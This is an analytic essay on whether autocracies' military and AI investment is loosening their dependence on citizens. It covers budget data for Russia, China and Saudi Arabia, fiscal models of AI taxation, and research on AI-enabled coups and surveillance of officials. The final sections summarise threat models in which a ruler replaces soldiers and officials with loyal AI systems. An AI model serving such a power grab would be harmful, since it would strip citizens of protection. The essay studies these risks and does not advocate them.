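Cooper (2026) estimates in *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* that Russia's military spending more than doubled in real terms between 2021 and 2025, while federal spending on civilian social policy, mainly pensions and benefits, fell by about a quarter. The civilian figure excludes military pensions and soldiers' benefits, which the government also counts as social policy.

| Year | Military spending, % of GDP | Civilian social policy in the federal budget, % of GDP |
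|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 7.5 | 2.6 |

Pensioners probably lost less than the table suggests. Most Russian pensions come from a separate fund, financed by payroll contributions, and when wages rise the fund needs less money from the federal budget. The average pension fell by almost 1% after inflation in 2024 and rose by 2.8% in 2025, to 23,400 roubles a month (about $280), according to the analysis site Re: Russia.

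Wiśniewska (2025) calculates in *Russia's 2026 budget* that social policy, education and health together make up 24.4% of the federal budget, a third less than before the invasion of Ukraine. The government also raised value-added tax from 20% to 22%, and the finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said the money would go to defence and security.

Russia's government had planned to cut military spending in 2026, but the military took nearly half of all federal spending in the first quarter, according to the economist Janis Kluge. The Moscow Times' *Russia Raises 2027 Military Spending by 27%, Budget Documents Show* (2026) reports that the 2027 plan gives defence a record 17.1 trillion roubles, 27% more than previously planned for that year. The new plan gives social policy 7% less than the earlier one, education 6% less and health 6.8% less, according to Meduza's *Reuters* (2026), a summary of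 documents that Reuters saw.

The earlier plan is a rough guide to what the government would have spent otherwise, so the difference is close to a direct measure of crowding out. The three cuts add up to about 0.7 trillion roubles, a fifth of the extra 3.6 trillion for defence. Some of the cuts would probably have happened anyway, because interest on government debt is also running more than 20% above plan. The final figures may be quite different. Belkin (2026) points out in *Butter melted down into guns* that the 2025 deficit was nearly five times the planned amount.

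#### Richer households and shorter lives

Meanwhile, most Russians' incomes rose. Real disposable income grew by 6.1% in 2023, 8.2% in 2024 and 7.4% in 2025, or about 23% in total. Unemployment was just over 2%, so arms factories, other employers and the army had to compete for workers. The official poverty rate fell to 6.7% in 2025, the lowest on record (Interfax's *Poverty level in Russia falls to all-time low of 6.7% in 2025* (2026)).

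These figures may overstate the gains in real incomes. The government has to raise pensions and benefits in line with official inflation, which gives it a reason to keep that number low, and low official inflation makes real incomes look higher. The gains were also uneven. Inequality reached its highest level since 2012, according to researchers cited in The Moscow Times' *Income Inequality in Russia Approaching Record Highs, Research Group Says* (2026). Income growth then slowed to about 3% in 2026, and Gallup polling found record pessimism among Russians about the economy and their living standards.

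Russian men are dying younger. Russia's statistics agency, Rosstat, has withheld much of its mortality data since the invasion of Ukraine, but in 2026 hackers obtained 11.6 million of its death records. *Rosstat leaks* (Shukiurov, 2026) uses them to calculate that male life expectancy fell to 65.3 years in 2025. It was 68.3 in 2019 and 67.9 in 2023, according to *Россия рухнула до уровня Уганды по продолжительности жизни мужчин* (Charter 97, 2026), a Belarusian news report based on a Bloomberg article. The leak seems genuine, since its totals differ very little from those Rosstat published for 2023 and 2024.

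The records include more than 490,000 war deaths. Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026) explains that journalists reached a total of at least 700,000 by adding soldiers listed as missing. Men's true life expectancy is therefore probably even lower.

Women lived 14.1 years longer than men in 2025, the widest gap on record. That puts women's life expectancy at about 79.4 years, up from an official 78.2 in 2019. If failing clinics had caused the men's decline, women would probably be dying earlier too, so most of the decline seems to come from the war itself.

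#### The price of a soldier

In September 2022 the Russian government called up 300,000 reservists, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. Since then it has relied mainly on paying men to enlist. By July 2026 a recruit in Dagestan, one of the country's poorest regions, could receive between 3.6 and 4.1 million roubles for signing up (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian regions raise military recruitment bonuses as enlistment falls* (2026)). The lower figure equals three years of the average Russian wage, or about thirteen years of the average pension.

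Russian officials reported 450,000 new recruits in 2024 and 422,000 in 2025. Kluge told Meduza (*Russia's military recruitment numbers remain steady, but how long can the regions*, 2026) that budget records of bonus payments roughly support these numbers, and that recruitment payments cost about 0.5% of GDP. In the first quarter of 2026, 71,216 men signed up, the fewest in three years, although bonuses had risen again.

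Regional governments pay much of this, and they also run schools and hospitals. In 2025 they set aside about half a trillion roubles for signing bonuses and about the same amount for wounded soldiers and the families of the dead. The total is more than half of the federal health budget. Federal transfers to the regions are about the same in roubles as in 2021, which is a large cut after inflation. Nearly all the regions that had reduced their bonuses in late 2025 raised them again in 2026, because Moscow pressed them to meet its enlistment quotas (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *From trench to grave* (2026)). Every region that raised its payments had planned a budget deficit.

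Unlike the school meals and health insurance that Britain and Japan introduced, these payments go only to men who enlist and their families. The need for soldiers still gives ordinary Russians some bargaining power, but only men willing to risk their lives can use it.

Russia does not clearly meet any of the three conditions for decoupling. Its army and arms industry have grown, but in more than four years it has failed to defeat Ukraine, a smaller neighbour. Oil and gas supplied 42% of federal revenue in 2022 and about 22% in 2025, so the state now depends more on taxing its own people. Welfare rose by one measure and fell by another. The regime is still in power, but it is running larger deficits to fund the war and has to offer recruits more money, even as fewer sign up.

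### China

China's official defence budget grew by slightly more than 7% a year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached about 1.78 trillion yuan ($245 billion). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that actual spending is considerably higher, but still only 1.7% of GDP in 2024. It also estimates that China's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 350 in early 2022 to about 600 in early 2025. By these measures, the Chinese state has become more powerful.

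Chinese people have also been doing better on average. According to official figures, life expectancy rose from 78.2 years in 2021 to 79.0 in 2024, and infant deaths fell from 4.9 per 1,000 births in 2022 to 4.0 in 2024. Real income per head grew by about 5% in 2024, roughly as fast as the economy.

The state is much less generous to people outside the formal workforce. About 180 million people, most of them elderly villagers, receive a basic pension whose national minimum was 143 yuan (about $20) a month in 2025. Many get somewhat more from local top-ups, but retired city employees typically get over 3,000 yuan. The government raised the minimum by 20 yuan that year, at a cost of about 43 billion yuan, and raised the defence budget by about 120 billion.

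That comparison shows the government's priorities, but military spending, at less than 2% of GDP, is too small to explain why Chinese households consume only about 40% of what the country produces, when the world average is more than half. The larger reasons are that China invests about 40% of its output in factories, railways and housing, and that families save a great deal because they can't rely on pensions and health insurance. Xi Jinping has defended limited welfare spending, warning in a 2021 article on "common prosperity" against a welfare system that encouraged laziness.

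Policy has since loosened a little. In 2025 the government introduced an annual payment of 3,600 yuan for each child under three, and spent 300 billion yuan subsidising people who traded in old cars and appliances for new ones. It was trying to revive demand and raise the birth rate, which fits the idea that rulers provide for people whose spending and future labour they need.

#### Still living on labour

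China's tax system depends heavily on what people make and buy. Value-added tax brings in nearly two-fifths of all tax revenue, and personal income tax about 8%. Workers and their employers also pay for most urban pensions through social insurance contributions. In January 2025 the government began raising the retirement age over fifteen years, from 60 to 63 for men and from 50 to 55 or 55 to 58 for women. Its willingness to annoy tens of millions of people by doing this suggests that it still needs their work.

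Local governments are under the most strain. They carry out about 85% of public spending, and for years they relied on selling land to property developers. Revenue from those sales fell from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024, after the housing market collapsed. Some local governments have paid teachers and officials late, and others have sent police into richer provinces to seize money from private firms, a practice that Chinese commentators call "deep-sea fishing". Officials who do this resemble Olson's roving bandits, because the firms they ruin pay their taxes elsewhere.

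A shrinking workforce gives the government reason to care about workers in general, but less reason to care about graduates whose skills employers don't want. In August 2025 unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was almost 19%.

The Chinese government is investing heavily in AI and the industries behind it. It set up a fund of 344 billion yuan for computer chips in 2024 and another of 60 billion yuan for AI in January 2025. In its "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, it set a target for AI devices and software agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. The chip fund's spending is spread over many years, so the amount spent each year is far smaller than the defence budget. There is not yet good evidence that the fund has taken money from pensions or clinics.

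China has become more powerful and its regime has survived so far, but it doesn't meet the condition of neglecting its citizens' welfare, since most people's lives have improved. It could probably do much more for poor villagers at its present income, but that was already true when its army was weaker.

### Saudi Arabia

Oil supplied about 60% of the Saudi government's revenue in 2024. Its 2025 budget allotted 272 billion riyals ($73 billion) to the military, 260 billion to health and social development, and 201 billion to education. The 2023 budget had allotted about 259, 189 and 189 billion. Planned health and social spending grew by more than a third over those two years, while planned military spending grew by about 5%. The military still takes more than a fifth of the budget.

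Citizens have done well by most measures. Life expectancy is nearly 79 years. Unemployment among Saudis fell from almost 13% in 2018 to about 7% at the end of 2024, partly because the government requires private firms to employ a quota of citizens. About ten million people benefit from a monthly cash payment for low- and middle-income families, which the government introduced in late 2017 as it cut energy subsidies.

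Saudi rulers need their citizens' taxes more than they used to. After oil revenue fell in 2020, the government tripled value-added tax to 15%, and non-oil revenue now covers a large part of its spending, although citizens' wages remain untaxed. Courts punish criticism severely. In 2023 a court sentenced a retired teacher, Mohammed al-Ghamdi, to death for posts on social media, and after an appeal another court gave him 30 years in prison instead. The government combines co-optation with targeted repression, as Gulf rulers did long before AI.

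Saudi Arabia is now investing oil money in AI. In May 2025 the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, launched Humain, a company that builds data centres and AI models. The Public Investment Fund, a state fund worth more than $900 billion, owns Humain. That November the United States allowed the company to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Like the offshore oil rigs in the Brazilian study, data centres bring in money but employ few people once built. If Humain succeeded, the Saudi state could have a second large source of revenue that doesn't depend on citizens' work. Humain is far from that point, since it is spending oil money and needs the US government's permission to get chips. That requirement gives the US government more influence over Saudi revenue plans than Saudi taxpayers have.

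Saudi Arabia fails the test for decoupling as far as citizens are concerned, because they have shared in the state's wealth.

#### Migrant workers

Foreigners made up about 42% of Saudi Arabia's population in the 2022 census, and they do most of the manual work. Their average welfare is hard to measure because official statistics often combine them with citizens. Many also return home when they fall ill, so their later deaths don't appear in Saudi figures.

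Human rights organisations have documented unpaid wages, work in extreme heat, and deaths among migrant workers in Saudi Arabia that officials recorded as natural without investigating the cause. In 2021 the government let many migrants change jobs without their employer's consent, but it excluded domestic workers, who are among the most isolated. An employer must pay a Saudi at least 4,000 riyals a month for that worker to count fully towards its quota of Saudi staff, but no general minimum wage protects foreigners.

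As elsewhere in the Gulf, migrants are needed but easy to replace or deport. Soviet and Chinese peasants were also needed and poorly protected, but migrants chose to come and often earn far more than they could at home. If state power is decoupling from people's welfare anywhere in the Gulf, it is among these migrants, whom the state never regarded as its own people.

### Britain, for comparison

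Democracies are rearming too. Patterson reports in *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom* that European governments raised military spending by 14% in 2025, and argues that their leaders want to maintain both military and civilian spending but that bond markets may prevent it. Voters also affect the choice. In a June 2025 poll that Patterson cites, 49% of Britons wanted more defence spending, but 57% opposed raising taxes to pay for it and 53% opposed cutting other spending.

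In February 2025 the British government promised to raise defence spending to 2.5% of GDP by 2027. It said it would pay for this by cutting foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, so most of the cost fell on people who can't vote in Britain. It also tried to save money at home, but had to back down. In 2024 it took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners, then gave it back to most of them the next year. In July 2025 it dropped planned cuts to disability benefits hours before a vote, because too many of its own MPs were going to rebel. Neither saving was meant specifically for defence, but the reversals left less money for everything else.

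Russia's lower house of parliament passed the 2026 budget in November 2025 by 348 votes to one, and Cooper notes that the vote against was a mistake. Siluanov could announce a tax rise for the army without risking an election defeat. In these cases, both the autocratic and the democratic governments want to spend more on weapons, but only the autocratic ones are free of that risk. In Britain, pensioners and disabled people could stop a cut after the government had announced it, while Russian pensioners depend on the Kremlin worrying about their mood. Democratic protection also has gaps, as the aid cut shows.

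### What AI has done so far

AI has played a small part in the budget and welfare trends in all three autocracies. War explains most of the trends in Russia, investment and a housing crash explain most of what has happened to Chinese households and local budgets, and oil explains most of what Saudis receive. States use AI in ways that bear on the four dependencies, but few of these uses have yet replaced many people.

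The war in Ukraine is the clearest test of whether machines reduce the need for soldiers. Drones now cause a large share of the casualties on both sides, and some use AI to stay locked on a target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. But people still fly most drones, and infantry still have to take and hold ground. Russia needed more than 400,000 recruits a year while drones were spreading fastest, and it also brought in North Korean troops. So far drones have mostly made the front more dangerous, which probably raises the pay needed to attract recruits.

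Governments are also starting to give office work to AI. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen, in southern China, introduced 70 "digital employees" based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They check documents and sort residents' complaints, and each digital employee has a human official responsible for it. Many Chinese hospitals have also installed DeepSeek's models, which may improve care. Neither use shows that the state needs fewer officials yet. Even staff cuts might not show this, because local governments short of money would want to cut staff with or without AI.

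AI is most established in policing dissent. In 2019 the Russian police used facial recognition to track down Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this had violated his rights. Moscow's police have since used the metro's cameras to detain other activists and men wanted for military service. But Russia also controls dissent without AI, through long prison sentences for criticising the war and an electronic register that stops men who ignore a draft summons from leaving the country, among other methods. Saudi Arabia likewise bribed a Twitter employee for information about the government's critics, as an American jury found in 2022.

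None of the three governments gets much revenue from AI yet. China and Saudi Arabia are spending public money on it in the hope of a return, and Russia has far less to spend. All three still raise their money from work, consumption and oil, much as they did before 2022.

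## Forecasts about public revenue when machines do the work

If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its money from the owners of the machines and have little use for its citizens as taxpayers. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, argue that governments in that position would neglect their people. Their case has four steps:

1. Governments build schools, roads and courts largely because productive citizens pay more tax, and because citizens can vote leaders out or revolt.
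2. AI learns to do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people, so income goes to the owners of AI, chips, energy and land.
3. Governments tax the companies that earn this income and no longer need taxes on wages.
4. Spending on people then brings the treasury no return, so governments cut it, and people without wages have little power to stop them.

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that rulers are selfish. They expect a state funded by AI profits to have less reason to support schooling and human inventiveness, and they expect citizens who pay little tax to take less part in politics. They think the damage could begin early, because firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire.

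### A richer state with poorer workers

To see how AI could affect the budget, suppose a country produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers, and the state taxes income from work at 30% and income from capital at 15%. AI then doubles output and cuts the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, to 20%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Income from work | 60 | 40 |
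| Income from capital | 40 | 160 |
| Tax on work | 18 | 12 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 24 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 36 |
| Part of revenue from work | 75% | 33% |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 18% |

Workers earn a third less, but the state has 50% more revenue and depends on them much less. The same tax system can pay for more than before, but not for services that grow as fast as output, because revenue has grown more slowly than the economy.

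The reason to invest in people gets weaker but doesn't disappear. Suppose better schools would raise everyone's pay by 10% without changing income from capital. The treasury would have gained 1.8 a year before the change and would gain 1.2 after it. But the state could now raise the same 1.2 by taxing capital at 15.75% instead of 15%, which is much easier than running better schools for fifteen years. In Olson's terms, the ruler's return on schooling has fallen, and the ruler now has easier ways to raise money.

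The example assumes a collapse in the labour share that no large economy has experienced. Kulveit and colleagues put the American share at around 60% for over a century. The share of income that companies worldwide paid to workers fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012, according to research cited in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* puts the usual decline at 0.1 to 0.2 points a year. At the faster rate, a fall from 60% to 20% would take 200 years. The argument therefore depends on AI replacing workers far faster than earlier machines did.

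Many people expect AI to create work as well as destroy it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes both the intelligence curse and the view that automation will cause explosive growth and many new types of work. If the second view is right, the labour share need not fall very far. Drago and Laine reply that AI is more like coal or oil than the plough, because its owners can earn from it without needing many people. They also don't think a preference for human workers would help much, because parents may want a human teacher for their children, but somebody still needs a reason to fund the school.

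Even if new jobs appear, they may take a long time to raise living standards. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point to "Engel's Pause", the years from about 1790 to 1830 when British output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Economic historians still argue about how badly workers did. But Britain defeated Napoleon and became the leading industrial power in those decades, so a state can grow much stronger before most of its people benefit.

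### A smaller change, worked out for Europe

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* simulates a more modest wave of automation. Governments in the European Union take about 37% of income from work and 20% of income from capital, and they pay for most schools and hospitals. In the main scenario, machines' share of the tasks in private firms rises from 54% to 59%, and their share in public services rises half as much. The economy grows by 12% and income from capital by 23%, but wages rise by only 2.8%.

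Tax receipts grow more slowly than the economy because the extra income goes mainly to capital, which governments tax less. If public services expand as much as people want when they get richer, the deficit widens by 0.87% of output. These services also become more expensive, because a hospital, for example, has to match the pay at more productive firms to keep its nurses but can hand less of its work to machines. This raises the cost of services by only 1.5% compared with other goods and accounts for only about a tenth of the extra deficit.

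If governments freeze services at their old level instead, the deficit shrinks by 1.54% of output. Growth from AI could thus pay for the services that Europeans have now, but not for the ones they would want by then. The break-even point is service growth of 7.3%, below the 11.3% that people want. Frozen services would shrink relative to an economy that had grown by 14%. Households could still be better off, since their private consumption rises by 17% in that scenario, but much of the gain goes to those who own capital.

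Governments could save money less visibly by letting cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy. The 0.87% figure assumes that pensions and other benefits keep pace with the economy. If they rise only with wages, their cost falls by 1.5% of output, which more than closes the gap. Pensioners' payments would not fall, but pensioners would fall behind people who own shares.

The results change most if foreigners own the machines. When foreign investors own all the new capital and governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit widens by 2.9% of output, even if services are frozen. Taxing the capital where firms use it reduces the increase to 0.8%, or 0.2% with frozen services. This seriously weakens the claim that governments will live on taxes from AI companies, because most countries have no large AI company. Irwin and colleagues add that these firms can avoid tax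 by moving ownership of their software to places with low rates. A government that gets no revenue from AI while its wage taxes shrink would still need its people but have less money to spend on them.

These are scenarios, not predictions. They leave out the cost of unemployment, since everyone who loses a task in the model finds other work. They also cover European countries, where voters expect public services, so the scenarios can't show what an autocracy would do with the same budget.

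### Replacing taxes on work

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider the extreme case, in which machines can do essentially all valuable work. Raising taxes on wages would not save the budget. The most that such a tax can collect, as a share of output, is

s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, an invented value, the ceiling is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%. Reaching the lower ceiling would take a tax rate of 91%. At a labour share of 5%, even the best-designed wage tax would raise less than 5% of output.

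Korinek and Lockwood recommend moving to consumption taxes, which the owners of AI would pay when they spend. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. It doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could raise as much as all current American taxes together. In the example above, the state collects 12 less than it would if it still took 24% of output. If households consumed two-thirds of output, the state could fill that gap with a 9% consumption tax. It could also do so by raising the tax on capital from 15% to 22.5%.

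Later, AI systems might use most of what the economy produces to build more AI, and a tax on human consumption would miss nearly all of that output. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting, since taking too much now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%.

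In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Matthew Weinzierl (2025) suggests that relying on taxes on consumption and capital would be a smaller change than it sounds, because most rich countries already tax both. He argues that fairly low rates would be enough if AI made everyone much richer. He also thinks that taxing the owners of capital makes people more willing to accept the system as fair, which gives rulers a reason to do so even if it slows growth a little. He worries more about how people will live once not working becomes normal, and would rather subsidise useful work than rely on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

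#### Money without dependence

Consumption taxes can raise revenue without giving a ruler any financial reason to care about people who live on benefits. Suppose the state pays a pensioner 100, and the pensioner spends it all on goods that carry a 37.5% tax. About 27 comes back to the treasury, so the state loses about 73. A ruler interested only in money would keep the 100 and tax what the owners of AI spend. The tax makes ordinary people valuable to the state only if they have income from another source, such as wages or shares. China's government already relies heavily on value-added tax, but most of the shoppers who pay it are spending money they earned.

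Public ownership has a similar weakness, because a government living on dividends needs its taxpayers no more than one living on oil. Korinek and Lockwood like the idea of a state fund that holds shares in AI companies, because it works as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little but the state can still tax wages, and if AI takes over people's work, the shares rise in value as wage taxes shrink. Kulveit and colleagues, however, warn that when the state hands out the wealth from AI, it gains economic leverage over the people who receive it.

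Giving the shares to citizens themselves would provide them with an income that officials don't hand out each month. Korinek and Lockwood call this policy Universal Basic Capital. It is probably the best of these policies for keeping people's bargaining power, but only where courts can stop a government from taking the shares back.

#### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. AI companies already charge for tokens. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The cloud companies that run the models would check and report the number of tokens. Each country would tax the tokens its residents used, so a poor country that imported all its AI could still collect some revenue.

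Irwin and colleagues want a tax on AI tokens passed soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax would be narrow because it would exempt tokens bought by businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would therefore not pay it. An ordinary value-added tax would more reliably collect revenue from that firm's customers. Companies can also run a model on their own computers without buying tokens, a problem that Irwin and colleagues leave for further research.

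*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys other ways American politicians are already trying to raise revenue from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure, financed by technology firms. Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Firms can move their data centres to avoid such taxes, or lobby against them. Still, these proposals came while nearly all tax revenue was independent of AI, which suggests that elected politicians start arguing about who should benefit before governments need the revenue.

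### Would governments still pay?

The fiscal models mostly show that governments could pay for welfare. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the best taxes for a planner who gives every citizen equal weight, but Drago and Laine doubt that real governments would behave that way. Better tax design can't settle this, because the disagreement is about what rulers want and fear.

Abundance would at least make generous public services easier to afford. In the example, services that cost 24 would fall from 24% of output before AI to 12% afterwards if their price stayed the same. AI might also lower the price, for instance by helping one nurse look after more patients. A ruler who only mildly wanted to be popular, or mildly feared riots, might then provide services that used to require strong pressure. The Gulf monarchies have done this for their citizens with oil revenue.

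In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that abundance could leave people comfortable even after they lost power. They don't expect that comfort to last, because greed and rivalry between states have no natural limit. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind a rival that spent the money on more data centres. Drago and Laine also think that rulers who buy off a discontented population can return to repression later, and that AI would help them spot threats. The argument about rivalry is plausible for a state in a close arms race, but less convincing for states with weak rivals or powerful allies, which have more room to spend on their people.

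Voter pressure is the strongest reason to doubt that governments provide welfare mainly for the tax revenue it brings in. Most rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools, although pensioners will never repay the money in income tax. Pensioners vote, and younger voters expect to need pensions themselves. China's government, which faces no such voters, pays elderly villagers only a very small pension. If this pattern holds, losing wage taxes would do more harm in autocracies, where mass schooling might suffer first because much of its value to the ruler comes from pupils' future work.

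Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but countries that were already relatively democratic avoided the harm. Their main example is Norway. Kulveit and colleagues are less sure that elections would keep working once the state no longer needed its voters. No established democracy has ever run on so little human work, so we can't tell from past elections who is right.

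### Still dependent on workers

So far, governments still appear to need their people's work. The tax figures in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* imply that governments in the European Union raised about twice as much from work as from capital in 2023. Company taxes made up only 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago and Laine think the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' budgets look more like that of Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil. These figures are a few years old, though, and AI has spread quickly since. Irwin and colleagues cite research that found young workers in jobs exposed to AI were losing ground while experienced workers were not, but they accept that nobody yet knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

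In the European simulation, the tax base shifts from work to capital even though everyone keeps a job, so employment figures alone might not show the change.

Forecasts of how far and how fast AI will replace workers vary widely. Weinzierl contrasts AI executives who warn that people will become obsolete with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who has forecast a far slower displacement that may stay limited indefinitely. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world output range from 1% to 45%. Drago and Laine expect gradual change because progress in robotics is slow. Even slow change matters for decisions that governments are making now. A child who starts school at six won't finish for a decade or more, so a ruler who cared only about tax revenue and expected machines to do most of the work by then would already have reason to doubt that the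 child's schooling would pay for itself.

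## Forecasts about soldiers, police and officials replaced by machines

A ruler who no longer needed taxes on wages would still need people to carry out orders, and those people can disobey. Two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. Other subordinates leak documents, steal from the budget or plot against the ruler. The political scientist Steve Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation that from 1945 to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power through coups by insiders.

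Disobedient subordinates can also protect the public. In August 2024 Bangladesh's prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled the country after army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on protesters to enforce a curfew. Most soldiers and police officers have relatives who use ordinary clinics and schools, so a ruler who treats the public very badly may lose the support of the security forces as well. Machines have no relatives who use these services, and nobody below the person who controls them could refuse an order to fire.

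### Loyal or able

Dictators who promote loyal subordinates over able ones end up with worse government. Political scientists call this the loyalty–competence trade-off. According to Gunitsky, Arendt thought that totalitarian rulers chose "crackpots and fools" because their mediocrity kept them loyal.

Suppose an able general would repel an invasion 90% of the time but has a 15% chance of carrying out a successful coup. A loyal, mediocre one would repel it 60% of the time and has a 2% chance. If p is the chance of an invasion, the ruler's chances of surviving are:

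- with the able general, 0.85 × (1 − 0.1p)
- with the loyal general, 0.98 × (1 − 0.4p)

The able general is the better choice only if p is above about 42%, so a ruler who feels fairly safe from invasion accepts a worse army. If AI monitoring cut the able general's chance of a coup to 5%, that threshold would fall to about 10%.

The same applies to ministers and provincial governors, whose mistakes can kill people. In China's famine, political fear helped keep the government from learning how little grain the villages had. A dictator who could safely employ able people, or get accurate figures from machines, would have a stronger state and might also cause fewer accidental disasters.

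### Watching subordinates and replacing them

In *The AI Autocrat* (2026), Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that dictators can escape the trade-off by using AI to watch subordinates more closely or to do their jobs.

China has already tried automated monitoring of its officials. Its Zero Trust system, as Gunitsky describes it, matched records across over 150 official databases and singled out 8,700 officials for suspected corruption. Its success alarmed the officials it monitored, and under pressure from them local governments began to abandon it in 2019. Newer tools may be harder to resist. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa 2026) argues that civil servants can obstruct abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe them, and that AI is making them easier to observe by combining records that used to sit in separate systems. The same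 tools could catch both an official who steals medicines and one who quietly ignores an order to evict a village.

Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state network RT, has said that some of its news anchors are AI creations, which "don't need a salary or insurance" and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years. Neither government has shown that it can keep these politicians' promises.

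Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, a head of state could fill the army and the ministries with systems loyal to one person. Strikes would achieve little, because machines could do the strikers' jobs. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped in the coup. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious about giving weapons to machines, but think that competition between states could rush them. They also think such a coup could happen in an established democracy, and voters there would then lose their protection too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, warns that leaders could wear the state "like an exoskeleton" if they had a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy.

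In selectorate theory's terms, replacing subordinates with machines shrinks the winning coalition. In the earlier example with square roots, shrinking the coalition from 1,000 people to 100 would cut the share of spending that goes to public goods from 50% to 9%. Those figures depend on made-up preferences, but Besley and Kudamatsu's evidence points the same way, since the autocracies that performed best were those where insiders could remove a bad leader.

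### Predictions that go wrong

AI used to find a ruler's opponents makes mistakes, and the ruler has to choose which kind to accept. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Software that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. With a lower threshold, the police miss fewer opponents but act against more harmless people, who become angry.

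Because real opponents are rare, even good software flags mostly the wrong people. Suppose a city of one million has 1,000 people who would organise a protest:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers flagged | 900 | 500 |
| Other people flagged | 49,950 | 999 |
| Organisers as a share of all those flagged | 1.8% | 33% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that more data and better engineering can't remove this problem, partly because people adapt. Chinese citizens wear masks, use coded language and move from public posts to private chats, while local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control at sensitive moments and then loosening it abruptly. Their example is China's zero-covid policy, which the government largely abandoned on 7 December 2022 after nationwide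 protests. The example fits loosely, since the protesters were objecting to lockdowns and few complained about software that predicts dissent.

Better software can reduce both kinds of error at once, even if it never eliminates them. Surveillance can also displace welfare without being accurate. In the earlier example of a town choosing between arrests and a clinic, arrests became cheaper once about one in 40 caught a radical, and the high threshold here does far better than that. But that example ignored the anger of people arrested by mistake, which Anastasopoulos and Lian stress.

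Repression may also spoil the data AI learns from. People who fear punishment stop writing what they think, which leaves censorship software with fewer honest examples. *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), tested this with an experiment and data on Chinese censorship. The software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy dropped further in crises, when people reveal their real views. Adding more data did not easily fix the problem. Current language models also learn from text written in places where people write freely, so the problem is probably smaller now than in 2023.

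### New people to depend on

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that AI can free dictators from dependence on people, because engineers must build, maintain and retrain the systems. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes chose new ones. Engineers can decide which threats the ruler sees, and the ruler can't judge their work. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched towards Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services for news. In a future revolt, engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours.

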